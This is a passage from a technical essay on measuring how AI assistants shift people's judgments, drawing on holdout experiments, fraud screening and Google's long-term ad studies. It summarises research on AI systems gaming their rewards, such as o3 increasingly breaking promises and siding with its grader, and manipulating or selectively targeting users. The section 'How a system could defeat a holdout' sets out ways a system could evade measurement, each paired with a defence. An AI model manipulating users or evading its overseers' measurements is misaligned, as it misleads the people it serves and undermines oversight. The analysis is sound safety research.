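| Accuracy of the predictions | Consultations needed | Decisions at 0.001% |
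|---|---|---|
| Predictions not used | 9,200 | 920 million |
| 99% | 380 | 38 million |
| 90% | 3,800 | 380 million |
| 70% | 11,400 | 1.1 billion |

A predictor that is right 70% of the time makes the estimate worse. A refined version of the method avoids this by giving less weight to poor predictions, but it has to estimate the weight from the same human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that prediction-powered estimates sometimes do worse than ordinary ones when labels are very scarce, and its software requires at least 15 labels. Even 100 labels can be too few, because if the system is 99% accurate, they would contain only about one disagreement, too few to estimate its error rate well.

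### The judge has a history

These methods all estimate the verdicts of today's judge when she has not seen the system's answer on the case in front of her. In the notation used for Ana, a consultation removes one output, $k$, from the judge's own exposure:

$$U_i(e_i - k,\ e_{-i},\ h_i,\ h_{-i}).$$

An erasure would remove $k$ from everyone's exposure. If nothing about the system's decision reaches the judge through other people before her verdict, random consultation gives the same result and identifies the one-answer baseline. It does not identify what she would say if the AI had never existed, because the past exposures $h_i$ and $h_{-i}$ are the same whether the coin comes up heads or tails.

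*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment in which interacting with a biased AI changed the answers people gave before seeing the AI's answer. Participants saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad. Working alone at first, participants chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Then, in each of 300 rounds, they gave an initial answer, saw the answer of an AI biased towards "more sad", and could change their own. Across these rounds, 56.3% of their initial answers were "more sad", rising to 61.4% in the last block. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase.

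A consultation in that last block would have recorded 61.4% as the independent human judgment, 11.5 points above where the same people started. More consultations would only have made that estimate more precise. Judging faces at a glance is very different from deciding what is harmful, and the drift occurred within one experiment, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a judge who uses AI in her own work would have far more than 300 rounds of exposure.

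Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define the missing quantity. Their "skilling effect" at time $t$ compares a person who had an algorithm's help until $t$ and then loses it with a person who never had it. For outcomes $Y_{it}$ it is the average of

$$Y_{it}(1, \dots, 1, 0) - Y_{it}(0, \dots, 0, 0).$$

If the outcome is Ana's usage rate and today's answer is the only help she would have had today, the effect is 29 − 34, or minus five points, which is the gap between her one-answer and one-person baselines. Studies that randomize only single decisions cannot measure this gap, because every decision is made by someone with a history of exposure. Wang and Baiocchi show that such studies also give biased estimates of the algorithm's overall effect when people come to trust it too much, tire of its alerts, or gradually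 learn when to rely on it. Of the 274 randomized trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes in behavior.

Their alternative is to randomize people. Some decision-makers always have the algorithm, some never do, and others start or stop at staggered times. Comparing those who have just stopped with those who never had it gives the skilling effect. The design assumes that what the algorithm shows one person does not affect anyone else's decisions. That may be reasonable for doctors reading scans separately, but colleagues pick up words from one another. The people who never had the algorithm would therefore show the one-person baseline rather than the no-AI baseline.

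Christiano sees an advantage in the predicted verdict changing with the environment. A judge who learns that an additive causes cancer will call it harmful, and a good predictor will anticipate this. But the AI is also part of the environment. If two years of its soothing answers to customers have made the judge more lenient, a good predictor will anticipate that too, and the marketplace will accept listings she would once have rejected.

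### Letting suspected fraud through

Payment companies have a version of this problem, and at least one, Stripe, has used random draws to deal with it. Manapat's talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, posted in 2018, describes the practice. A model gives each card payment a risk score, and Stripe blocks payments that score above a threshold, such as 50. Nobody can then observe whether a blocked payment would have been fraudulent. When Stripe trained a new model a year after the first, it performed much worse, although the method and the amount of data were the same, because the first model had been blocking much of the fraud that the second needed to learn from.

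The simplest remedy is to let through a random 5% of the payments that the model would block. Manapat illustrates this with a million payments.

| Risk score | Payments | Outcome observed | Fraud observed | Estimated fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

Each released payment represents 20 high-scoring payments, so the 4,000 frauds among the released payments imply 80,000 among all high-scoring payments. Of the payments the model would block, 80% are fraudulent, and the model detects 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. When Stripe trains the next model, it gives each released payment a weight of 20.

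Releasing payments at the same rate for all scores wastes money on obvious fraud. Stripe therefore releases more payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with a score near 100. Each released payment then gets a weight of one divided by its chance of release. The marketplace could use the same method to consult its judge more often about borderline listings. However, a payment with a release chance of 1 in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000. Stripe's measurements jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window used to compute them.

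Manapat recommends making one draw for the whole checkout session rather than one for each attempt. A fraudster whose card fails will try it again, and ten separate draws at 5% would give him a 40% chance of getting through at least once.

Releasing a payment reveals its actual outcome, which no judge can provide. If the payment was fraudulent, the cardholder will probably dispute it within weeks or months. An investigator who examines a blocked payment can only say how suspicious it looks, and Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* that investigators overlook some fraud. The marketplace's judge has the same limitation, because she reads a description of a product she may never have used. The marketplace could release a small random share of the listings it would otherwise reject, then find out whether buyers call a product harmful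 after using it for a while and whether anyone got hurt.

This knowledge is expensive because, as Tax and colleagues at Booking.com point out, a company has to let some fraud through on purpose. Manapat imagines a risk team allowing $10,000 a month for it. A marketplace could hardly allow injuries in the same way, so for dangerous products it would have to rely on the human judge.

Outcomes, like a slow judge's verdicts, also arrive late. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that late labels cannot establish the current error rate without an assumption about how fast it changes. Any record of past audits is consistent with all of today's automated decisions being wrong, and also with none being wrong. Deng therefore adds an allowance for the age of the evidence. If audits that are three months old show an error rate of at most 2%, and the company assumes that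 the rate rises by at most half a percentage point a month, today's rate is at most 3.5%. The company has to choose that monthly limit before seeing the audit results, which cannot confirm it.

In the abstract of an earlier talk, Manapat says that random release approximates the payments that would exist "in a world without the original model". That is true only if people would attempt the same payments with and without the model. Tax and colleagues describe fraudsters who change their attacks until one succeeds, so the released payments come from people who have already adapted to the screening. Fraudsters who gave up because of the screening do not appear in the released payments. To learn what they would have attempted, Stripe would have to switch off the screening for whole groups of businesses, long enough for fraudsters to notice.

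## Agents that can alter the data defining their goal

Fraudsters adapt to a payment company's screening because they gain when a payment gets through. An AI system similarly has an incentive to influence any measurement that defines its goal. The hypothetical system that proposes products earns an extra point a week for each product that people stop calling harmful. If a holdout group's answers decide which products count as harmful, the system gains by changing those answers or affecting which ones the designers collect.

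The usual theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards, does not account for an agent altering the data that defines its goal. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains, the theory places the source of the reward outside the agent's environment, where the agent cannot affect it. In practice, the computer that stores the rewards and the people whose answers determine them are both part of that environment.

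### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. In the paper's example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. The child can expect a reward of 10 if the goal is to be a banker, but only 1 if it is to be a doctor.

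A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it should expect to end up with. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker", which is worth 10 points, and the father will say "doctor", which is worth 1. The child can then choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, and will ask the mother even if doing so costs one point, because 9 is still more than 1. Yet asking her is now the worse choice under either goal taken separately, since it yields 9 instead of 10 for a banker and 0 instead of 1 for a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process will produce this kind of certain loss for some relabelling of its reward functions.

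A learning process is influenceable if the goal depends on what the agent does, beyond what its actions reveal about the world. Formally, let $h$ be the agent's full history of actions and observations, $\mu$ a possible world and $R$ a reward function. The process is *un*influenceable if some rule $\eta$ assigns goals to worlds such that

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

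The world then determines the goal, and the agent's history is only evidence about which world it is in. For example, if the child's parents always agree, asking either one just reveals what both think.

Some processes are influenceable but not riggable. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it is rewarded when its own side loses. Either way, there is a 50% chance that its goal will be a win for white, so the expected goal is the same. But against an equal opponent, and ignoring draws, an agent that keeps the original goal gets an average reward of 0.5, while one that reverses it can lose on purpose and get almost 1.

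Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because it learns about facts the agent cannot change. The converse is true only in a weaker sense. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function, and therefore the same best behavior, if they allow a large enough set of possible worlds. The constructed goals can be strange, so the theorem doesn't make the chess player's trick acceptable. For example, when all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely and both parents say "banker", the child's constructed reward is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

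Randomized experiments that compare averages can miss an AI system's influence when it changes usage in opposite directions in different places. Suppose that half of all towns would call a food additive harmful, and that only those towns have customers for it. A system that reversed the verdict in every town it served could sell the additive wherever there was demand. Half of the served towns would still call it harmful, as would half of the holdout towns, so the comparison would show no effect. Researchers would have to separate towns with customers from those without, compare served and holdout towns within each group, and choose that division before seeing the results.

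### Taking the goal from a default policy

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximize whatever reward function will be in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write its own reward function and put it in the envelope. It can't affect its goal if the instruction instead refers to what was in the envelope an hour ago, or to what would have been there an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. With the last instruction, it could still put a message in the envelope, but doing so would give it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

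In general, the designer picks a default policy $\pi$ and defines the goal as what the original learning process would have produced if the agent had followed it:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\,P(R \mid h).$$

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid, with money one square north of the agent's starting point and a stethoscope one square south. The father stood one square west and the mother two squares east, and each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the correct goal was the career she would name. The standard agent instead adopted the answer of the first parent it reached, and if it asked neither, its goal was an even mixture of the two careers.

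| What the agent knows about the answers | Standard agent, by its own goal | Standard agent, by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother for an answer it already knows, because it gets the full reward for the money only if it hears her answer. In the second, it avoids both parents and takes the money, since half of a banker's reward is more than a doctor's. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, although only the mother's answer counts.

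For the word "harmful", the natural default policy is to serve nobody. The goal would then depend on the no-AI baseline, $U_i(0,0,0,0)$, so the construction no longer helps, because this is the same counterfactual that a holdout is meant to estimate. The agent on the grid either knew what the mother would say or could walk over and ask her, but a system that has served a town for two years can't go back and find out what the town would have said without it.

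Suppose the system considers two worlds equally likely. In one, people would have called 40 products harmful without the system, and its answers brought the number down to 28. In the other, new safety studies brought the number down to 28, and the system's answers had no effect. The people it serves would respond the same way in both worlds, so data from them cannot change the odds. Its best estimate of the baseline stays at 34, the average of 40 and 28, which is wrong in both worlds. A holdout group would show which world is the real one, because leaving out a random sample of people amounts to following the default policy for them, provided that the system's influence does not reach them through others.

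The construction removes one incentive even when the estimate is bad. If the goal is the number that people would have called harmful, the system can't change it by soothing customers. But designers have to substitute an estimate for that number. If they use the holdouts' average in a survey, the system can gain by changing the survey result, which makes the learning process riggable again.

Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that designers have to settle a great deal in advance, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers might, for example, have to specify what counts as asking a parent.

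More recent work relaxes the assumption that people stay the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several earlier methods for inferring rewards from imperfect human behavior assume a fixed policy, and instead infers the reward function of someone who is still learning. That helps when people change through practice, but someone also has to determine how much of the change the AI caused. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses people's preferences about how they want to change to limit how far a system may shift them. Enforcing that limit requires estimating how far the system has shifted them, and therefore where they would have been without it.

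### How a learner can gain by changing its users

The agents in these examples understand what their actions will do to their goal. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that much simpler learners can also end up exploiting auto-induced distributional shifts, which are changes that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can learn to predict better, or it can make its users more predictable by changing their interests or driving away the ones whose clicks are hardest to predict.

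Developers often try to prevent this by training the learner only on its immediate reward. The incentive to change users still exists but is hidden, meaning the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. Krueger and colleagues devised small tests of whether such incentives stay hidden. In one, based on the prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. An agent that optimizes only for the current round should never cooperate. In the product example, cooperating corresponds to giving a soothing answer today that makes customers more lenient tomorrow.

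Agents with ordinary training almost never cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best. With this change, many agents cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. They did so even when replacement followed every round and depended only on that round's score. This is likely because an agent that cooperates today probably also cooperated yesterday and is now collecting the benefit, so selection favors it. Q-learning, which estimates the average reward that has followed each action, sometimes led to the same unwanted cooperation without any selection. In 10 of 30 runs the agent ended up cooperating most of the time, but only from a starting point the researchers had chosen to make this possible.

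Another experiment simulated 20 news recommenders, with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The simulation's rules guaranteed some drift, so the relevant finding is that population-based training increased it. It did so only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and below that level it reduced the drift. This suggests that better learners are more likely to find the incentive to influence users.

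Today's language models may not need further training to exploit such a loop. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) shows that a deployed model's outputs change the world, which affects its later outputs, and that a model can pursue an objective through this loop with harmful side effects.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment. With ten learners and ten copies, each learner moves to the next copy after every step. A learner that cooperates still loses half a point, but the next learner to arrive gets the full point. Population-based training keeps the learners that outscore the others, so cooperating becomes a disadvantage. In the tests, swapping reduced cooperation almost to its level under ordinary training. The main exception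 was a population of ten learners with replacement after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

A company could apply this to word usage by rotating ten separately trained systems among ten towns and scoring each on its current town. A system that made people more lenient would then raise the score of the next system there. There must be enough towns that no system returns to one before the developers choose which systems to keep. Since influence on a word can last for years, the rotation would have to be slow or include a great many towns.

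Swapping also requires that the populations don't influence each other. If people in one town talk to people in another, a system moved from the first to the second may benefit from its own earlier work. The populations must also stay similar. In the news simulation they drifted apart, so what worked in one stopped working in another. There, swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift that selection had caused, and without selection it mostly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues consider swapping unsuitable for that setting.

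Swapping fails most clearly when the learners share an interest. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a two-player prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player gets −1. If there is a 50% chance that the players' actions will be swapped, each expects 0.5 when exactly one of them defects. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. Cooperation is usually welcome in a prisoner's dilemma, but in Krueger and colleagues' test it is the behavior that designers want to avoid. If ten learners divide their total reward equally, each act of cooperation takes half a point from the group's total and adds one point to it, whichever learner receives that point.

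Ten copies of one model, all rewarded for the company's total revenue, would share an incentive to influence people to call fewer products harmful. Replacing the copies with competitors' systems would weaken this incentive, because each company would be paying for influence that also benefits its rivals. But since every company that sells products would gain from this influence, the competitors would still have a reason to cooperate if they could agree to share the cost.

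Even when rotation works, it removes only the gain from influencing people. Every town still has a system serving it, and that system's answers may make people more lenient by accident. Rotation therefore identifies none of the three baselines, and a company that uses it still needs holdouts to measure uninfluenced usage.

### Does training make models side with their grader?

A holdout survey used for scoring is a kind of grader. Designers want the system to avoid what people would call harmful if it had not influenced them, but they can reward it only for what the survey records. As Dai pointed out about oracles, designers can't tell from scores alone whether a model is pursuing the goal or a favorable verdict from the grader.

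*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other copy's documents, the two preferences are reversed. The more the copies' behavior differs in the direction of what each believes the grader rewards, the stronger the dependence.

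An earlier version of the method failed because it changed beliefs about only one party at a time, and models inferred that the other parties probably wanted the same thing. Making the grader's preferences conflict with another party's removes this ambiguity.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needed that tool to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

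| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. The pattern also appeared for trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little during training.

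Training a model to cheat on coding tests had a similar effect. The average gap in the grader's favor on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 points in a modified version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in a modified version of Kimi K2.5.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model side with its grader, but it comes mostly from short coding tasks, and the trend during training comes from a single run. Training on the invented documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. None of the models could influence a survey or the people answering it. The results still make it risky to assume that a model trained against a holdout survey will care about uninfluenced usage rather than the survey result. They also limit what good behavior in testing can prove, since the late version of o3 was very honest when it believed that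 honesty earned the reward.

### How a system could defeat a holdout

A system could guess who is being measured. Suppose it serves 100,000 people, and researchers compare 1,000 of them with a holdout group whose usage rate is 40. If the system can identify the 1,000, it can leave their rate at 40 while lowering everyone else's to 28. The comparison will show no effect, although the system has lowered the average rate among the people it serves by 11.88 points. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that language models trained on feedback from simulated users can learn this kind of selectivity. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating the rest appropriately.

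The defence is to choose the 1,000 at random after the period of influence has ended, just as Christiano's random draw comes after the system has acted, so that there is no selection for the system to guess beforehand. Researchers can't delay choosing holdouts, who must go without the system from the start, but they can keep the list out of the system's data and have someone else run the survey. They can also train a separate model to predict who is a holdout from everything the system can see. If that model does better than chance, the data reveals something about who the holdouts are. Even if it doesn't, a more capable system might still be able to identify them.

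The system could also influence holdouts through other people. Suppose it makes the people it serves call 12 fewer products harmful, and holdouts pick up a quarter of that change from friends and newspapers. The number of products holdouts call harmful then falls from 40 to 37, so the system can propose 63 products instead of 60. It would gain most by using phrases that people like to repeat. Researchers can hold out whole communities with few outside ties, and vary the share of people served in other communities to estimate how much influence reaches holdouts. But whole communities are harder to hide, because a town with no users is conspicuous.

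Such defences can be useful even if they are imperfect. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models a similar contest, in which someone imitates another type of person so that a regulator will offer a better incentive. The person weighs what they lose by imitating against the improved chance of a good offer. In the product example, the system gave up 100 points to soothe customers and recovered them within nine weeks when customers' own answers defined "harmful". If holdouts define the word and a quarter of the influence leaks to them, the system gains only three points a week and needs 34 weeks to recover the 100 points. Soothing is then still worthwhile for a system that plans most of a year ahead. If only a tenth of the influence leaked, recovery would take 84 weeks.

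An agent could also influence the data through the wording of the survey. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether changing the question could shift the preferences people express and the reward function learned from them. One rewording improved the learned reward function, while another had inconsistent effects. An agent that helped write a survey about harm could look for wording that produces lenient answers, so the designers should write the questions without its help.

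Finally, a system could change usage before anyone measures the baseline. If it lowers everyone's figure from 40 to 34 before researchers draw the holdout group, the holdouts will start at 34 as well. Randomization can't undo an influence that both groups have already received, so the researchers would conclude that uninfluenced usage is about 34.

The remedy is to use a record that dates from before the system could affect it, as in the example of the envelope. A company launching a new system can survey people first and hold some of them out from the first day. Researchers can later compare the holdouts with the early survey and, if their usage has changed, look for a cause, such as a new law or a leak. For an assistant that millions of people already use, it is too late to draw a holdout group that it has never influenced. People who stop using it now would still have a history with it,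 like the marketplace's judge.

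## Google's advertising experiments: measuring what users have learned

Researchers can measure how past exposure to a product changes people's behavior if that exposure was assigned at random. Google has done this for the ads in its search results. People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore ads in general, which is called ads blindness, while good ads make people more willing to click, which is called ads sightedness. Both are forms of user learning, a change in how people respond to a product because of their past exposure to it. Another example would be learning from an AI assistant, over two years, to use the word "harmful" more leniently.

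Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang worked in Google's search ads group. They explain their methods in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, which summarizes their 2015 paper *Focus on the Long-Term*.

### Why a longer test is not enough

In an A/B test, a company gives version B of a product to randomly chosen users and version A to the rest. Early results can mislead. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) points out that worse search results make people search more at first and give up on the search engine later. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its news homepage with one for the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, probably because confused users kept trying it, and the increase shrank rapidly from day to day.

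Running the test for months gives people time to learn, but the difference between the groups then has two causes. The groups see different ads today, and months of seeing different ads have changed how they respond to ads. Suppose Google shows one group extra ads for twelve weeks. The figures below are invented and show the share of ads that people click.

| Group | Day 1 | Day 84 |
|---|---|---|
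| Normal ads throughout | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Extra ads throughout | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Extra ads on that day only | 4.0% | 4.3% |

The gap between the top two rows grows from 1.0 to 1.4 points, but only 0.3 of that 0.4-point increase comes from learning. The other 0.1 comes from the change in season, since on day 84 the extra ads produce a gap of 1.1 points even among people who have never seen them before.

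Nobody could tell without the bottom row. Learned effects are often much smaller than immediate ones, and many things can change the immediate effect. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore found it "basically impossible" to correct for such shifts with statistical models, and they changed the experiment instead.

### The post-period and the daily comparison

A post-period is a stretch of time after the test in which both groups get the same version.

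1. Before the test, both groups get version A. A difference at this stage would point to faulty randomization.
2. For several months, one group gets B while the other stays on A.
3. Both groups get A. They now see the same kind of ads, so any difference in how often they click comes from the months they spent apart.

In the example, everyone would get normal ads on day 85, and the two groups might click 5.1% and 5.4% of them. The drawback is that Google can't measure what users have learned until the treatment ends.

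The cookie-cookie-day comparison gives a result every day. A cookie is a small file that lets a website recognize a browser, and Google randomizes by cookie because it often doesn't know who is using the browser.

1. One set of cookies gets version B every day.
2. Each day, a random draw picks a new set of cookies from a large pool and gives them B for that day only. On all other days the pool gets A, and the draw almost never picks any particular cookie.
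3. Google compares the two sets on the same day. Both are getting B, so the difference comes from what they got before.

The comparison is between the bottom two rows of the table. A slightly extended version of Sadeghi and colleagues' model shows why it works. Let $\alpha + \beta_t$ be the average click rate under version A on day $t$, $\tau_t$ the immediate effect of B on that day, and $\delta_t$ what people have learned from B by then. The two sets average

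$$\alpha + \beta_t + \tau_t + \delta_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha + \beta_t + \tau_t,$$

and subtracting leaves $\delta_t$, however much the season has altered the immediate effect.

Sadeghi and colleagues prefer a method that needs no daily draw. They subtract the day-1 gap between the ordinary B and A groups from the gap on day $t$, which gives $\delta_t + (\tau_t - \tau_1)$. This equals the learned effect only if the immediate effect has stayed the same. In the example it gives −0.4 instead of −0.3. They argue that large seasonal distortions of this kind are rare. Microsoft uses the method to screen many experiments for learning.

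The daily comparison is still a standard benchmark, although it wastes data. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* that when people join a test at different times, many pairs of groups contain the same information. On day 10, for example, people who joined on day 3 have had one more week of exposure than people who joined that day. Their method averages all such pairs, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In 100 simulated tests built on two weeks of real click data, it produced confidence intervals half as wide as the daily comparison's. Microsoft's method produced the widest intervals, although Sadeghi and colleagues had calculated that it should usually be more precise than the daily comparison. Their calculation assumes a fixed number of users divided among the groups. In the simulations, users kept arriving,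 and Microsoft's method, as Simionato and colleagues applied it, ignored everyone who joined after the first day.

### What people learned, and how fast

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number of ads and the way Google ranks them. In each case, people's average willingness to click moved towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve, and one learning rate fitted all ten:

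$$\delta_t \approx \delta_\infty\,(1 - e^{-rt}).$$

A common rate allows extrapolation. If half of the eventual change occurred within 30 days, seven eighths would occur within 90, and an effect of −0.30 measured at that point would imply a final effect of about −0.34.

Each study took about three months, so even Google had few to work with. A model based on ad quality, meaning the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they led to, predicted the direction and size of the learning. Hohnhold and colleagues take this as a sign that they were measuring real changes in people, since there is no obvious reason why ad quality should predict an error in handling cookies. This is a good argument against most errors, but it is weaker against the possibility that people who left skewed the results. Poor ads may drive away the people who used to click most, which would make those who stay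 look as if they had learned to ignore ads.

Based on these results, Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for an ad's long-term effect on users, and over two years it cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business, which a short test would probably not have predicted.

In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied the minimum gap between ads in the mobile feed, with about a million members at each fixed setting. The comparison group was some 50 million members who had a 0.42% chance of getting the test setting and otherwise saw the normal feed. The learned effects were much smaller than the immediate ones, but most were still developing after three months. They stabilized quickly for daily visitors and more slowly for people who rarely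 visited. A single learning rate may therefore fit ten changes to one product but not all of that product's users.

There is even less reason to expect an exponential curve for a word. Such a curve is steepest at the start and then flattens, which makes sense when each person learns from what they see themselves. A new way of using "harmful" might instead spread from person to person, slowly at first and then faster. If it did, fitting Google's curve to the first three months would underestimate the change.

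### When the system learns as well

Google's designs attribute every effect of past exposure to the user. But a system that picks ads based on a person's past clicks also changes during the experiment. After 84 days of version B, it has different records on that person than it would have under version A, and it may now show them different ads. *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (2023), by Evan Munro and co-authors, proves that this biases the cookie-cookie-day comparison.

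The problem is easy to see if $Y(u, s)$ is the click rate under version B today, where $u$ is the version the user got in the past and $s$ is the version that produced the system's records. The daily comparison measures

$$Y(B,B) - Y(A,A) = [Y(B,B) - Y(A,B)] + [Y(A,B) - Y(A,A)].$$

The left bracket is user learning, and the right bracket is personalization. Suppose the records from twelve weeks of extra ads let the system choose better ads, which raises the click rate by 0.2 points. The measured effect of −0.3 would then be the sum of −0.5 from people learning to ignore ads and +0.2 from better ad selection. More data would not separate the two, because each group's records come from the same ad history that its users experienced.

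Munro and co-authors propose designs that create the missing combinations by intervening in the personalization. For example, Google could randomly select some of the cookies that have long had B and, for one day, choose their ads using the records of similar cookies that have always had A. That would give an estimate of $Y(B,A)$, and subtracting $Y(A,A)$ would leave only user learning. The proposed designs recovered the correct effects in simulations. Predicting long-term effects from a medium-length experiment also requires assumptions about the shape of the learning curve. The designs also can't remove the influence of past personalization, which helped choose the ads that people learned from.

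A post-period has the same weakness if the system keeps its records, because the same settings can still produce different ads. The problem is worse for an assistant with a memory. If its memory includes the fact that Ana works for a food company, it may answer her question about an additive differently than it would answer a newcomer's. Comparing what the two then call harmful would partly measure the effect of the answers they had just received.

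### Two weeks without the assistant

For word usage, a simple way around this is to switch the assistant off, so that there is nothing left to personalize, and ask people directly. Suppose a random half of 2,000 people have used an assistant for two years while the other half were holdouts, and the company then withdraws it from everyone for two weeks. At the end, all 2,000 say which of the same 100 cases are harmful.

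In the notation used for Ana, the two groups' usage rates are averages of

$$U_i(0,\ 0,\ h_i,\ h_{-i}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad U_i(0,\ 0,\ 0,\ h_{-i}).$$

The difference identifies how much of the average effect of people's own past conversations with the assistant remains after two weeks. If everyone resembled Ana, past users would call 29 cases harmful on the first day without the assistant, and holdouts would call 34 harmful. Two weeks later the figures might be 30 and 34, because one point of the five-point learned effect has faded. The holdouts' 34 is close to the one-person baseline, although their friends have also spent two weeks without the assistant. The experiment still can't measure the no-AI figure of 40.

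Erasures and random consultations would record 29 as Ana's own usage. The withdrawal shows how far that figure is from what she would have said without her history.

It can't show whether the change is permanent. The table gives the gap between the groups if it starts at five points and fades at different speeds.

| How the gap fades | After two weeks | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
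| Halves every two weeks | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Halves every year | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Never | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

After two weeks, the bottom two rows differ by about a tenth of a point. If individual usage rates have a standard deviation of 12 points, a comparison of 1,000 people with 1,000 others has a margin of error of about one point. A two-week withdrawal can therefore rule out rapid forgetting, but it can't distinguish a change that takes years to fade from a permanent one. That would require a longer withdrawal, and few people would give up a useful tool for years for a study of word usage.

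Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran a small experiment of this type in *When ChatGPT is gone*. Sixty-one students did creative tasks unaided on day 1. For the next five days, 31 of them had ChatGPT's help, and on day 7 nobody did. The ChatGPT users' large advantage in the quality of their ideas mostly disappeared on day 7. But their ideas had become more alike, and still were on day 30. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity on day 1 was 0.35 among ChatGPT users and 0.36 among the others. On day 30, it was 0.39 among ChatGPT users and 0.33 among the others.

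The last figures come from a single task, listing uses for a sponge, and the paper is carelessly written in places. Its text reports no significant difference in novelty on day 30, but one of its tables shows a significant advantage for the ChatGPT group. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that habits revert just because performance does. *Does Generative AI Make Us Think Alike*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, also suggests that the growing similarity may persist after people stop working with AI.

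Unlike Google's post-period, a withdrawal is also something people notice. Hardly anyone misses an ad, but past users who lose an assistant they valued may be annoyed or turn to a competitor's, and either reaction could change how they answer the survey. Holdouts have lost nothing, so they would not react this way. A daily comparison would avoid this problem by giving the assistant to a few randomly chosen holdouts for one day and comparing them with long-term users. With a million holdouts and 1,000 chosen each day, each person would be chosen about once every three years. This would keep the holdouts nearly free of influence, but it would bring back the problem of personalized answers.

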